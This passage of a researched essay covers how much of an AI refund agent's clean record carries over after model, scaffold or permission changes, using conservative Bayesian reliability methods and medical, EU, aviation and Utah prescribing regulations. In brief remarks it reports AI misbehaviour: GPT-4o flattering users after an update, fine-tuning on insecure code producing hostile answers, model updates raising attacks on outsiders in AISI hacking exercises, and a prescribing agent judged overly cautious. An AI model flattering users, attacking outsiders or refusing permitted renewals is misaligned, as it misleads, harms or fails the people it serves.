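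Edits to instructions can have significant effects, but the effects are harder to predict from the size of the edit. Besides the 3% drop in Claude Code, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models reports that the safety instructions on its chat website improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. A change to the refund policy can affect every case the new wording covers, so the retailer can pick out those cases and test them.

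Kang and colleagues removed agents' files and showed that the effect of memory depends on the model. Anthropic found that keeping notes during a card game helped Fable 5 three times as much as it helped Opus 4.8. An agent whose notes have never made much difference may begin to rely on them after a model upgrade.

Reasoning effort clearly matters for hard coding work, but neither Anthropic's account nor users' complaints show how much it matters for a routine refund. There is even less evidence about context limits. *Your Agent Changed Under the Model Name* (2026) reports that OpenAI reversed an increase in Codex's limit that July, but it did so because the increase had used up customers' allowances too quickly. Adding a single tool is another common change, but few studies have isolated its effect on an agent's existing work.

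Most of the experiments also count completed tasks on difficult benchmarks, where agents often fail. The experiments are far too small to detect a rise in serious errors from 0.1% to 0.2% of refunds, which would double the retailer's losses from such errors. Replaying old refunds with the new scaffold would help, but less than it does for a new model. If the retailer adds a courier-tracking tool, for example, the old log won't contain the tracking results the agent would have seen. The retailer will have to recover them from the courier or test the tool on new refunds while a clerk checks each one.

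## Calculating how much of an old record counts for a new version

The vendor has replaced the model, and the new version hasn't handled any refunds yet. The head of customer service could count all 4,600 old refunds towards it, or none. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises the same all-or-nothing way of assessing self-driving cars. Counting the whole record can make the retailer overconfident, and discarding it means paying a clerk to repeat months of checking.

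*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives a method for counting part of an old system's record toward its replacement. It is meant for cases such as a nuclear plant replacing its protection software with a version that everyone expects to be better. The assessor uses the method to calculate how bad the new system could be, given only the few beliefs they can defend.

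### The worst case before any testing

The method needs three numbers:

- pA is an upper bound on the old agent's failure rate.
- α is the doubt about that bound, meaning the probability that the old failure rate was above pA.
- c is the confidence that the new agent is no worse, meaning the probability that its failure rate is no higher than the old agent's.

The 4,600 clean refunds give pA = 0.001 and α = 0.01. Strictly, the 99% bound describes how rarely an agent with a failure rate above 0.001 would produce a clean run this long, whereas α is a probability about this agent's own failure rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) warns against confusing these two kinds of confidence. The two numbers are almost equal here if the retailer initially treated every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For now, let c be 0.9.

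If the old bound is correct and the new agent is no worse, the new failure rate is at most pA. The bound is wrong with probability α, and the new agent is worse with probability 1 − c. Even if these two misfortunes never coincide, the chance of one or the other is only α + 1 − c. Both beliefs therefore hold with probability at least c − α. In the worst case, the new agent fails at the rate pA when they hold and on every single task when they don't:

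expected failure rate = (c − α) × pA + (1 − c + α) × 1 = 1 − (c − α)(1 − pA)

The expected failure rate averages over everything the retailer is unsure about, so it is also the chance that the next refund goes wrong. For the refund agent, it is 1 − 0.89 × 0.999, or about 11%. At 300 refunds a day, the retailer would have to allow for about 33 serious errors.

Almost all of this comes from the possibility that the new agent gets every refund wrong. Nobody at the retailer believes it does, but the three numbers don't rule it out. The retailer can rule it out with a handful of test refunds.

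### What the first clean refunds add

An agent that always fails can't get through even one refund cleanly. Once the new version has handled n refunds without a serious error, the most damaging possibility is an agent with some failure rate z, low enough to have a fair chance of passing the tests but high enough to do harm. Bayes' theorem weights each possibility by its chance of producing a clean run, so the expected failure rate becomes

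[(c − α) × pA × (1 − pA)^n + (1 − c + α) × z × (1 − z)^n] / [(c − α) × (1 − pA)^n + (1 − c + α) × (1 − z)^n]

The assessor then chooses the z that maximizes this quantity. For ten refunds without an error, z is about 9.6%. An agent that failed this often would pass all ten tests more than a third of the time.

The table compares the result with a fresh start, which ignores the old record and treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand (a uniform prior). After n clean refunds, the fresh start gives an expected failure rate of 1/(n + 2).

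| Clean refunds by the new version | Worst case, c = 0.5 | Worst case, c = 0.9 | Worst case, c = 0.99 | Fresh start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 11% | 2.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 0.51% | 0.17% | 8.3% |
| 100 | 0.39% | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.98% |
| 1,000 | 0.129% | 0.104% | 0.101% | 0.100% |
| 10,000 | 0.103% | 0.100% | 0.100% | 0.010% |

The old record helps most at the start. With c = 0.9, ten clean refunds bring the expected failure rate down to 0.51%, while a fresh start would need about 193 to reach the same rate. The advantage then shrinks, and after about 950 clean refunds the fresh start gives the lower rate.

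The comparison favors a fresh start, because a uniform prior isn't cautious. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculated how many clean tasks would justify 99% confidence that the next 46 would also go well. With a uniform prior, it took 4,602. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three broad ranges of failure rate, and assumed the worst within each range. This raised the number to between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where they drew the boundaries.

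### Why the bound stops at 0.1%

The worst case never falls below pA, however many refunds the new agent completes without failure. The retailer believes that the old agent's failure rate was at most 0.1% and that the new agent's rate is no higher. A worst-case calculation takes both rates at their upper limits, so it assumes that the old agent failed on exactly 0.1% of refunds and that the new one fails exactly as often.

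An agent with that failure rate would have only about one chance in 22,000 of completing 10,000 refunds without a failure. The retailer would normally conclude from such a record that the agent's failure rate is lower. But it has given no probability to the old agent having a failure rate below 0.1%, so the record cannot bring its estimate below that figure. Littlewood and colleagues admit that this degree of caution is unhelpful.

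The proposed remedy is to say more about the old system. Some reactor protection programs are simple enough that an assessor can see a real chance that they have no faults. If that chance is 50% and the other numbers stay the same, the worst case falls to 0.0037% after 10,000 tests without a failure. But a language model that reads free-form complaints is unlikely to be fault-free.

A more modest option uses only the record the retailer already has. The 4,600 clean refunds make the retailer 99% sure that the failure rate is below 0.1%, and also 90% sure that it is below 0.05%. With pA = 0.0005 and α = 0.1, the worst case starts higher, at 20%, but falls to 0.058% after 1,000 clean refunds, well below the figure for a fresh start. Both calculations are valid, so the retailer can use whichever gives the lower figure at each stage. The floor at 0.1% therefore comes partly from summarising a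 long record in a single number.

### Using the old record as the starting belief

The retailer could more simply use all its beliefs about the old agent's failure rate as the prior for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues prove that this is optimistic, though it looks cautious, when the new agent is certainly no worse than the old one (c = 1).

Their example describes the old failure rate with a Beta(0.9, 900) distribution, a standard curve that spreads probability over rates from 0 to 1, in this case with an average of about 0.1%. A Beta(a, b) distribution is convenient because n clean tasks turn it into Beta(a, b + n), whose average is a/(a + b + n). With c = 1 the results are:

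| Clean tasks by the new version | Old distribution reused as the prior | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.047% | 0.050% |
| 10,000 | 0.0083% | 0.0138% |
| 100,000 | 0.0009% | 0.0026% |

This happens because of cases where the old agent was poor. Suppose it failed on 1% of tasks. Reusing its distribution treats the new agent as if it might also fail on 1%, and 10,000 tasks without a failure rule that out almost completely. But if we assume only that the new agent is no worse than the old one, its failure rate could also be lower, such as 0.024%. An agent with that rate would complete 10,000 tasks without a failure about 9% of the time, so the tests rule out that rate much more slowly, and it continues to raise the expected failure rate.

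At 1,000 tasks the difference is too small to matter for refunds. It would matter to someone who needed a very low failure rate and planned to prove it with a very long test.

### When more old evidence lowers confidence

A manager is more likely to ask how sure the retailer is that the failure rate is below some limit than to ask for its expected value. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) extended the method to answer this question in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*. Their version also requires a belief about the probability θ that each system meets a target ε, which is stricter than the limit.

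In one example, a company wants 95% confidence that its self-driving car has fewer than one fatal event per 100 million miles. It is already 90% sure that the car meets a target a hundred times stricter. If it ignores miles driven with an earlier version or in an earlier city, it needs 75.5 million miles without a fatality. Suppose it also counts those earlier miles and is 95% sure that the change of version or city did no harm. A short old record then increases the number of new miles required. A longer one reduces it, but beyond a certain point each additional fatality-free mile in the old record increases it again.

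This happens because the company has not said when the 5% of harmful changes would occur. In the worst case, they occur when the old car was excellent, so the better the old car looks, the more likely the new one is to fall just short. Salako and colleagues expect readers to find this belief unreasonable, but they point out that the company's stated beliefs don't rule it out.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove the paradox with a stronger assumption, which they call unconditional improvement. The new system must be no worse with probability c whatever the old system's true failure rate was. As the old record grows without limit, the confidence that the new failure rate is below p then approaches

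c(1 − ε)^n / [c(1 − ε)^n + (1 − c)(1 − p)^n]

For the retailer, let p be 0.1%, ε be 0.01% and c be 0.9. Its confidence is 90% before any new tests, 95% after about 830 clean refunds and 99% after about 2,660. If it had ignored the old record and started with even odds that the agent met the stricter target, reaching 99% would have taken about 5,100 clean refunds. In effect, a very long record lets the retailer use its confidence that the change was harmless in place of its confidence that the agent is good. Before new testing, its confidence can't exceed c.

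The assumption suits a deliberate repair or an added safety check, where engineers can compare the two designs directly. It is harder to justify for a newly trained model. Even if new models usually outperform old ones, a retailer whose old model happened to be exceptionally good at refunds has more reason to expect a decline.

### Discounting old refunds by a fixed weight

Medical statisticians who want to reuse patients from an earlier trial often do something simpler. They choose a weight w between 0 and 1, and the old trial's n₀ patients then count as w × n₀, as *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* explains. The usual name is a power prior, because the calculation raises the probability of the old data to the power w. For data consisting of successes and failures, *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* gives the formula.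 In the refund agent's terms, a starting belief of Beta(a, b) and an old record of x errors and y clean refunds combine into

Beta(a + wx, b + wy)

With a uniform starting belief and w = 0.25, the 4,600 old refunds count as 1,150. The expected failure rate is 0.087% before the new version has processed any refunds, and 0.046% after it has processed 1,000 without a failure.

The weight w is easy to confuse with c, the probability that the new version is no worse. A manager who is 90% sure that it is no worse might set w to 0.9, which gives an expected failure rate of 0.024% with no new tests, whereas the worst case for c = 0.9 was 11%. The results differ because a fixed weight counts the old record as a smaller amount of good evidence, while c = 0.9 leaves a 10% chance that the old record is misleading.

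Choosing w is the main difficulty, and *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* calls it the major criticism of the method. According to *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis*, researchers can set the weight themselves or estimate it from the data. Estimating it would not help the retailer much. A new version that fails on 0.2% of refunds has a better than even chance of completing its first 300 without an error, and its record would then appear to agree perfectly with the old version's clean record.

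Drug companies are also tempted to borrow too much from earlier trials. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance that covers such borrowing, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (FDA, 2026). According to the summary in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026), its central message is that companies must justify priors based on earlier trials and work out in advance, often by simulation, how the design will perform.

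The retailer can check a weight with a calculator. Suppose it will stop reviewing payments once the weighted old refunds and the new clean ones add up to 4,600, but the new version fails on 0.2% of refunds, twice the limit. With a weight of 0.25, the new version must complete 3,450 clean refunds and has about one chance in 1,000 of doing so. With a weight of 0.9, it needs only 460 and will pass about 40% of the time. A retailer that wants a simple rule can reasonably use a fixed weight, but it should choose that weight by this kind of check, not by how similar the two versions feel.

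### Where confidence in "no worse" could come from

Littlewood and colleagues know of no assessor who has put a number on c, although several industries rely on the idea informally. The belief concerns only the total failure rate, so it can be true of an update that still introduces regressions where nobody is checking.

One source for the value of c is the history of similar changes. Programmers trying to fix a fault succeed more often than they make things worse, so Littlewood and colleagues suggest 0.5 as a cautious value of c for a bug fix. This reasoning doesn't transfer easily to a new language model, because the vendor changed it for many customers and tasks and may not have considered refunds. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars, where a change meant to improve performance may not improve safety.

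The retailer could count releases instead. In AISI's 100 simulated hacking exercises, for example, three of the five updates within a model series lowered the rate of attacks on outsiders and two raised it. That count supports a c of about 0.6 for that kind of conduct, but the retailer can conclude much less from it about refunds.

An added safeguard gives much stronger grounds for counting the old record. Salako and colleagues consider a system to which engineers add an independent monitor that can only trigger the safe action. Anything that makes the new system fail would also have made the old one fail, unless the monitor causes the failure, so the failure rate can't otherwise rise. If the retailer adds a program that blocks any payment larger than the original order, the agent will almost certainly make no more wrongful payments than before. It could still make a larger number of serious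 errors overall, because a faulty order record might lead the program to refuse customers who are owed money. The retailer should therefore use a high c for wrongful payments and a lower one for wrongful refusals.

Mathematical analysis of the program can also support c by checking many possible paths through the code against a specification. This is realistic for the part of the scaffold that issues payments, but not for the model, because nobody can write a complete specification of how a model should respond to every complaint.

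Stress testing compares two sets of conditions instead of two versions. Salako and colleagues describe a test with the same kinds of task as normal operation but more of the difficult ones. A system that does well on this test should do at least as well in normal operation. The argument depends on knowing which tasks are difficult, and updating a language model can change which ones are. If the new version has trouble with refunds that the old one handled easily, a test weighted toward the old version's difficult tasks may be easier for the new version than normal operation.

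Replaying the old cases with the new version could make c almost unnecessary, because 4,600 correct decisions would be direct evidence about that version. A replay is not quite equivalent to live work, since a customer in a stored case can't answer a new question or react to a differently worded refusal. But it is cheap and provides better evidence than anyone's opinion of the vendor.

If the retailer is unsure of c, it can try several values. Before any testing, raising c from 0.5 to 0.99 lowers the worst case from 51% to 2.1%. After 1,000 clean refunds, the same change lowers it only from 0.129% to 0.101%. A company that can afford to have a clerk check 1,000 refunds will therefore learn more from the check than from arguing about c. The choice of c matters most when testing is expensive or the decision can't wait.

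### Wider permissions as a change of task mix

Even if the vendor changes nothing, the old record may apply only in part to a new permission. Let q₁, q₂ and so on be the agent's failure rates on different kinds of task, and t₁, t₂ and so on the shares of its work that each kind makes up. The overall failure rate, in the formula that Salako and colleagues use, is

t₁q₁ + t₂q₂ + …

Suppose staff used to send most refunds above $100 to a senior colleague, so only 2% of the agent's cases were that large. The retailer now wants the agent to handle and pay all of them, which would raise the share to 20%.

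| | Failure rate | Share of work before | Share of work after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds up to $100 | 0.01% | 98% | 80% |
| Refunds above $100 | 0.5% | 2% | 20% |
| Overall failure rate | | 0.020% | 0.108% |

The agent's failure rate rises more than fivefold without any change to its weights, instructions or tools. An agent with these failure rates has a 40% chance of completing 4,600 refunds under the old mix without a serious error, so the old record might not have shown this risk.

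The retailer wouldn't know the failure rates in the table, but it can still use the record to calculate an upper bound. Only 92 of the 4,600 clean refunds were large, so the zero-failure formula gives a 99% upper bound of about 5% for large refunds. If the agent makes errors only on large refunds, and these are now a fifth of the work, a 5% failure rate on them is a 1% failure rate overall. The overall bound has risen tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, as has the share of large refunds, from 2% to 20%.

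To bring it back to 0.1%, the retailer needs about 920 clean large refunds in total, or 828 more. The record for small refunds is still good enough, so the retailer does not need another 4,600 refunds of every kind. The clerk can concentrate on large refunds, provided the retailer weights the results by how often each kind will occur. Zhao (2026) recommends the same weighting in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* for any test that deliberately includes more of the difficult cases.

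Zhao argues that a language model's reliability can only be stated for particular users and conditions. He cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If nine tenths of a user's questions were of the first kind and the rest of the second, the model would succeed about 87% of the time. With the opposite mix, it would succeed about 59% of the time.

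Permissions also affect how much harm an error does. Zhao's example is a support assistant that answers billing questions but can't act on accounts. The company accepts it if there is 95% confidence that fewer than 2.5% of conversations contain a serious failure, which about 120 conversations without one would establish. If the company then let the assistant issue credits, an error that used to produce a wrong answer, which the customer might have questioned, would produce a wrong payment. The 2.5% limit would be too lenient even if the assistant made no more mistakes than before.

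When the new conditions are easier, the reasoning about c applies to conditions instead of versions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider a car that moves from winter to summer driving, where the share of adverse situations falls from 14% to 9%. They set the confidence that summer is no worse at 0.9. In their worst-case calculation, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. Even an unchanged car in easier conditions therefore gets little credit for its record, and a retailer that gives its agent harder work has no grounds for claiming that much.

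Littlewood and colleagues cite the Ariane 5 rocket as a case where such a claim was wrong. Its engineers reused a navigation unit that had worked well on Ariane 4, believing that the new rocket would be no more demanding, and the first flight failed in 1996.

The weighting also can't account for kinds of task that are missing from the old record. Suppose refunds to business accounts will make up 1% of the agent's work under the new permission, and the agent has never handled one. Despite its 4,600 clean refunds, it could get every one of these wrong, which would put its overall failure rate at 1% or more. The retailer should list such cases before it grants the permission and keep sending them to a clerk until the agent has a record on them.

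## What regulators require when an approved system changes

The retailer can decide for itself how much of the old agent's record to count. A company that makes heart monitors or aircraft has less freedom, because a regulator approved the original product and has rules about which changes that approval covers. Most of these rules would not apply to a refund agent, but regulators have decades of experience with changed products, and some of their mistakes are well documented.

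### Medical devices and substantial equivalence

Most moderate-risk medical devices in the United States reach the market after the manufacturer shows the FDA that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, meaning a device already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. Its technological characteristics must also be the same, or differ without raising different questions of safety and effectiveness. If they differ, the manufacturer needs evidence that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The manufacturer is claiming that the new device is no worse than the predicate, but doesn't have to estimate the probability that this is true.

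A device cleared in this way can become a predicate, so small differences can add up over a long chain. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one recalled implant back through dozens of earlier devices. Each comparison looked reasonable to reviewers, but the FDA cleared the implant without a clinical trial.

The FDA is stricter about changes to a device that a manufacturer already sells. The manufacturer must apply again if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it makes a major change to the intended use. The manufacturer first decides for itself whether a change meets this test, and records its reasons. Under the FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes, manufacturers should compare the changed device with the version the agency last cleared, rather than with the most recent version. A retailer could easily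 copy this rule for an AI agent. Twenty small edits to the agent's instructions may each look harmless compared with the previous version, but together they may amount to a different refund policy.

### Approving changes in advance

These rules work better for a device that changes every few years than for a model its manufacturer wants to retrain every few months. In December 2022 Congress created the predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer seek approval for a device and for future changes to it at the same time. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

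Suppose a manufacturer makes a program that flags possible bleeding on brain scans and expects to retrain it for a new brand of scanner. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the manufacturer's plan for such changes has three parts. The first describes each intended change, including which parts of the device it affects and whether every hospital will receive the same update. "Retrain the model on scans from brand B, without changing what it looks for or which patients it is for" is closer to what the FDA wants than "improve the model", which would be too vague.

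The second part is a protocol for making and testing each change. It covers where the new data will come from, how the manufacturer will keep test scans separate from training scans, and how it will retrain the model. It also sets the pass marks before anyone sees the results. The manufacturer might commit to a model that finds at least 95% of bleeds on brand B and no fewer than before on the older scanners. If the retrained model misses either mark, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The protocol also covers how the manufacturer will deliver the update, tell users about it and monitor the device afterwards.

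The third part assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users shows why changes need to be assessed together, since each one had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

The plan doesn't cover a new intended use, a change that the manufacturer didn't list, or a change tested differently from how the plan describes. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application too. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA gave the example of software that raises an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. Retraining it to give fewer false alarms could fall within the agreed changes. But if the retrained software could also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, and the manufacturer wanted to advertise this, the FDA would have to review the new claim.

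Congress also limited which version of a device with a plan can serve as a predicate. A competitor must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, before any changes made under the plan.

Of the four regimes, this is probably the best example for an organisation that fine-tunes its own agent, but it is much less useful to one that rents a model. The retailer could write a plan for retraining on its own refund cases, but it can't describe in advance what its vendor will change in the next release. It could only commit to a test that any new release must pass. It couldn't add the FDA's other safeguard, a limit on how different the new version may be.

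### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Before selling such a system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider does this assessment itself.

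The provider has to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 3, a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. For a system that keeps learning after release, changes the provider specified in advance and documented are not substantial. This exemption resembles the American change control plan.

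Suppose an employer uses an agent to rank job applicants and the agent's provider moves it to a new model. If the provider's original assessment did not plan for the change, a new assessment is needed if the new model affects compliance. The Act is less clear on this than it should be, because its definition of a substantial modification covers a change by which compliance "is affected", while Recital 128 in the preamble covers any change that "may affect" it. Under the first wording, a provider could test the new model, find that it still meets every requirement, and conclude that no new assessment is due. The second wording would cover nearly every change of model. The preamble gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example, so a cautious provider would treat a new model as a substantial modification unless it had planned for the change.

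Responsibility can also move to another company. Under Article 25, an employer that substantially modifies the system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The same happens if the employer uses a general-purpose chatbot for a high-risk purpose, even without changing the software.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

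### Who answers for a fine-tuned model

Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use the amount of computing in training as the main test:

| Computing used in training, in arithmetic operations | Consequence |
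|---|---|
| More than 10²³, for a model that generates text, speech, images or video | The Commission normally treats it as a general-purpose model |
| More than 10²⁵ | The Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties on testing, security and incident reports |
| Fine-tuning that uses more than a third of the original model's computing | The company that fine-tuned the model becomes the provider of the modified model |

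If a company can't find out how much compute the original model used, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model. A company that exceeds the threshold when modifying a model without systemic risk has to document only its modification.

Hardly any business that fine-tunes a model will come near these figures. Engineers estimate the computing used in training with a simple formula, in which a token is a word or part of a word:

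operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 32 billion weights on 18 trillion tokens takes about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, so the one-third threshold is about 1.2 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning that model on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each takes about 5.8 × 10¹⁷, two million times less than the threshold. Yet 6,000 examples of insecure code were enough to make GPT-4o give hostile or harmful answers to unrelated questions. The threshold is therefore a very poor guide to whether a model's behavior has changed, though it may be a sensible way to decide who has to write the documentation.

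The guidelines also treat everything the original developer does to a model after its main training run, including further training, as part of the same model's life. Under this approach, GPT-4o and all of OpenAI's updates to it would count as one model. The developer's duties continue throughout that life, and developers of systemic-risk models must keep assessing them, but an update does not restart those duties as a new model would.

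### How the 737 MAX inherited its approval

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 as an amendment to the 737's type certificate, the document that approves an aircraft's design. The original 737 dates from 1967. A changed aircraft generally has to meet current safety standards, but its manufacturer may use older standards for parts that the change does not affect, or where meeting the current standard would be impractical or add little to safety. This avoids repeating much of the work on parts with decades of good service.

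The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward, and they tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added a program called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down and make the aircraft handle more like its predecessor. At first, MCAS could act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when sensors measured both a high angle between the wing and the airflow and high forces on the aircraft. This version could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees.

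In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the condition about forces, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation. A fault in a single sensor could now make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. According to a 2020 report by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, key FAA certification engineers did not know about this revision.

When Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem, as they would on an older 737. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the tail without reproducing the sensor fault that might cause this, which in a real failure also set off several other warnings. Pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS because Boeing had asked to leave it out. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019,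 killing 346 people.

An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, examined the approval in 2019. It recommended that regulators assess how every change affects the whole aircraft, not only the parts the manufacturer listed as changed. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, act only once per event and leave pilots enough control to overcome it. Pilots also had to train in a simulator.

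Most of the old 737's safety record probably did apply to the MAX. The danger came from a new component whose authority grew after the first assessment, and from an assumption about pilots that nobody had tested under the new conditions. The refund agent could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the retailer adds a small program that reissues failed payments, tests it with a $20 limit, and later raises the limit to $2,000. The model and its record of 4,600 clean refunds would be the same, but one wrong signal from the bank could now make the agent pay a large refund several times. The clerk who was supposed to notice may not know the program exists.

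### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's rules come closest to the retailer's problem, because the state widens an AI agent's permissions as its record grows. The state can agree to suspend some licensing rules for a company that wants to test an AI product under supervision. Doctronic, a health technology company, has such an agreement for an agent that renews existing prescriptions for common medicines. The agent checks the patient's identity and prescription, asks about side effects and other medicines, and then approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. It can't prescribe anything new, change a dose or renew controlled substances. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* reported in July 2026 that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

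The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft", sets out three phases of physician review. For the first 250 patients, physicians review every prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards. After that, they check 5–10% of renewals each month.

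The signed agreement specifies 250 patients in all, but some early accounts gave a different number. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (January 2026), a law firm's summary, described 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The state has since moved towards this stricter version. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the Office has approved the move. If the groups match the agreement's drug classes, of which there are at least nine, the first phase now takes at least 2,250 prescriptions.

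This improves on the original rule, under which Doctronic could have passed the first phase mostly by renewing blood pressure pills and then renewed antidepressants with no prior review. The retailer should count large refunds separately for the same reason.

### Whether a new model restarts a phase

Neither Doctronic's agreement nor the safety protocol requires a phase to restart when the company changes its model, though either side can end the agreement at any time. The protocol provides for changes to the system, including "regular updates to clinical guidelines and safety parameters" and the use of feedback from clinical outcomes in the AI's training.

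If Doctronic had replaced its model after the 200th patient under the original rule, the new model would have needed only 50 more patients to complete the count of 250. Even if physicians had found no errors in those 50, the 95% upper bound on the new model's error rate would have been about 6%, compared with 1.2% for an unchanged model with no errors in 250 cases.

The Office can still refuse to approve the next phase, ask for more detailed reports if Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, or end the pilot. Doctronic must use integrity checks on its software and log every decision, which could help the Office work out which version handled which patient. But an official would first have to learn of the change and decide that it matters. Doctronic could reasonably argue that the agreement already permits routine updates, because the agreement includes the company's proposal, which mentions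 them.

### What the first results belong to

The results from Doctronic's first five months already raise this problem. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The 97% figure is less impressive than it looks, because second opinions on cases the first physician hadn't approved could only raise it. The State of Utah's undated *Healthcare AI* slides report that reviewers agreed with the agent as often as with each other, which is somewhat reassuring.

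The agent declined to renew in the other 28% of cases. Physicians considered 31% of those refusals too cautious, and one of Doctronic's chief executives told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The additional approvals may well help patients who are waiting for medicine they need, but they would come from cases that the earlier version refused, so the 91% figure doesn't measure how often physicians would agree with them. A version that refers too many cases to a doctor is also much safer than one that wrongly approves the same number. Under an American change control plan, Doctronic would have had to state in advance how far it might loosen the system and what test the looser version had to pass.

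About three months into the pilot under the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state's own status report mentioned no serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the Office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

### The medical board's objection

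In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. It wanted the state to suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. According to Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, the board's medical argument was that renewing a prescription requires a clinician to reassess the patient.

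The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. Officials promised to involve the board more closely and later set up a joint working group.

The reply is convincing about the first phase, since a physician who reviews every case can catch a bad update along with any other error. It doesn't answer the board's objection to the later phases, when patients will receive medicine before any physician has looked at the decision and an unannounced change of model could do the most harm. As of early November 2026, Tanner reported that a practitioner was still authorising every request, so the pilot had apparently continued past its original 12 months without leaving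 the first phase.

### Nolla's terms and the other pilots

In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot that gives an AI agent more responsibility. Nolla Health's agent can diagnose mild acne and issue a first prescription, but only from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports smaller numbers than Doctronic's. The state's terms for Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, come from a Utah Department of Commerce briefing.

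| Company | Physician approves first | Physician reviews afterwards | Later checks | Required agreement with physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 patients, now 250 prescriptions per group of medicines | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | The signed agreement names the measures but sets no figure |
| Legion | 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Above 98%, then above 99% |
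| Nolla | 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | Weekly sample | At least 95%, with no missed safety stops, under the Office's general terms for such pilots |

It seems odd that the agent with the harder job needs the shortest record. Even if it makes no errors with 100 patients, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3%. The requirement is lower partly because a poorly chosen acne cream usually does less damage than the wrong heart medicine. The Office's general terms for pilots that diagnose and treat are also stricter in other ways. Two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage, and the Office says pilots advance based on evidence rather than a schedule.

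Those terms also include a reset, which Doctronic's signed agreement lacks. A company must report any critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours, and its agent then returns to full physician review. A new model would not trigger the reset, so it would keep the old one's permissions until one of these events occurred.

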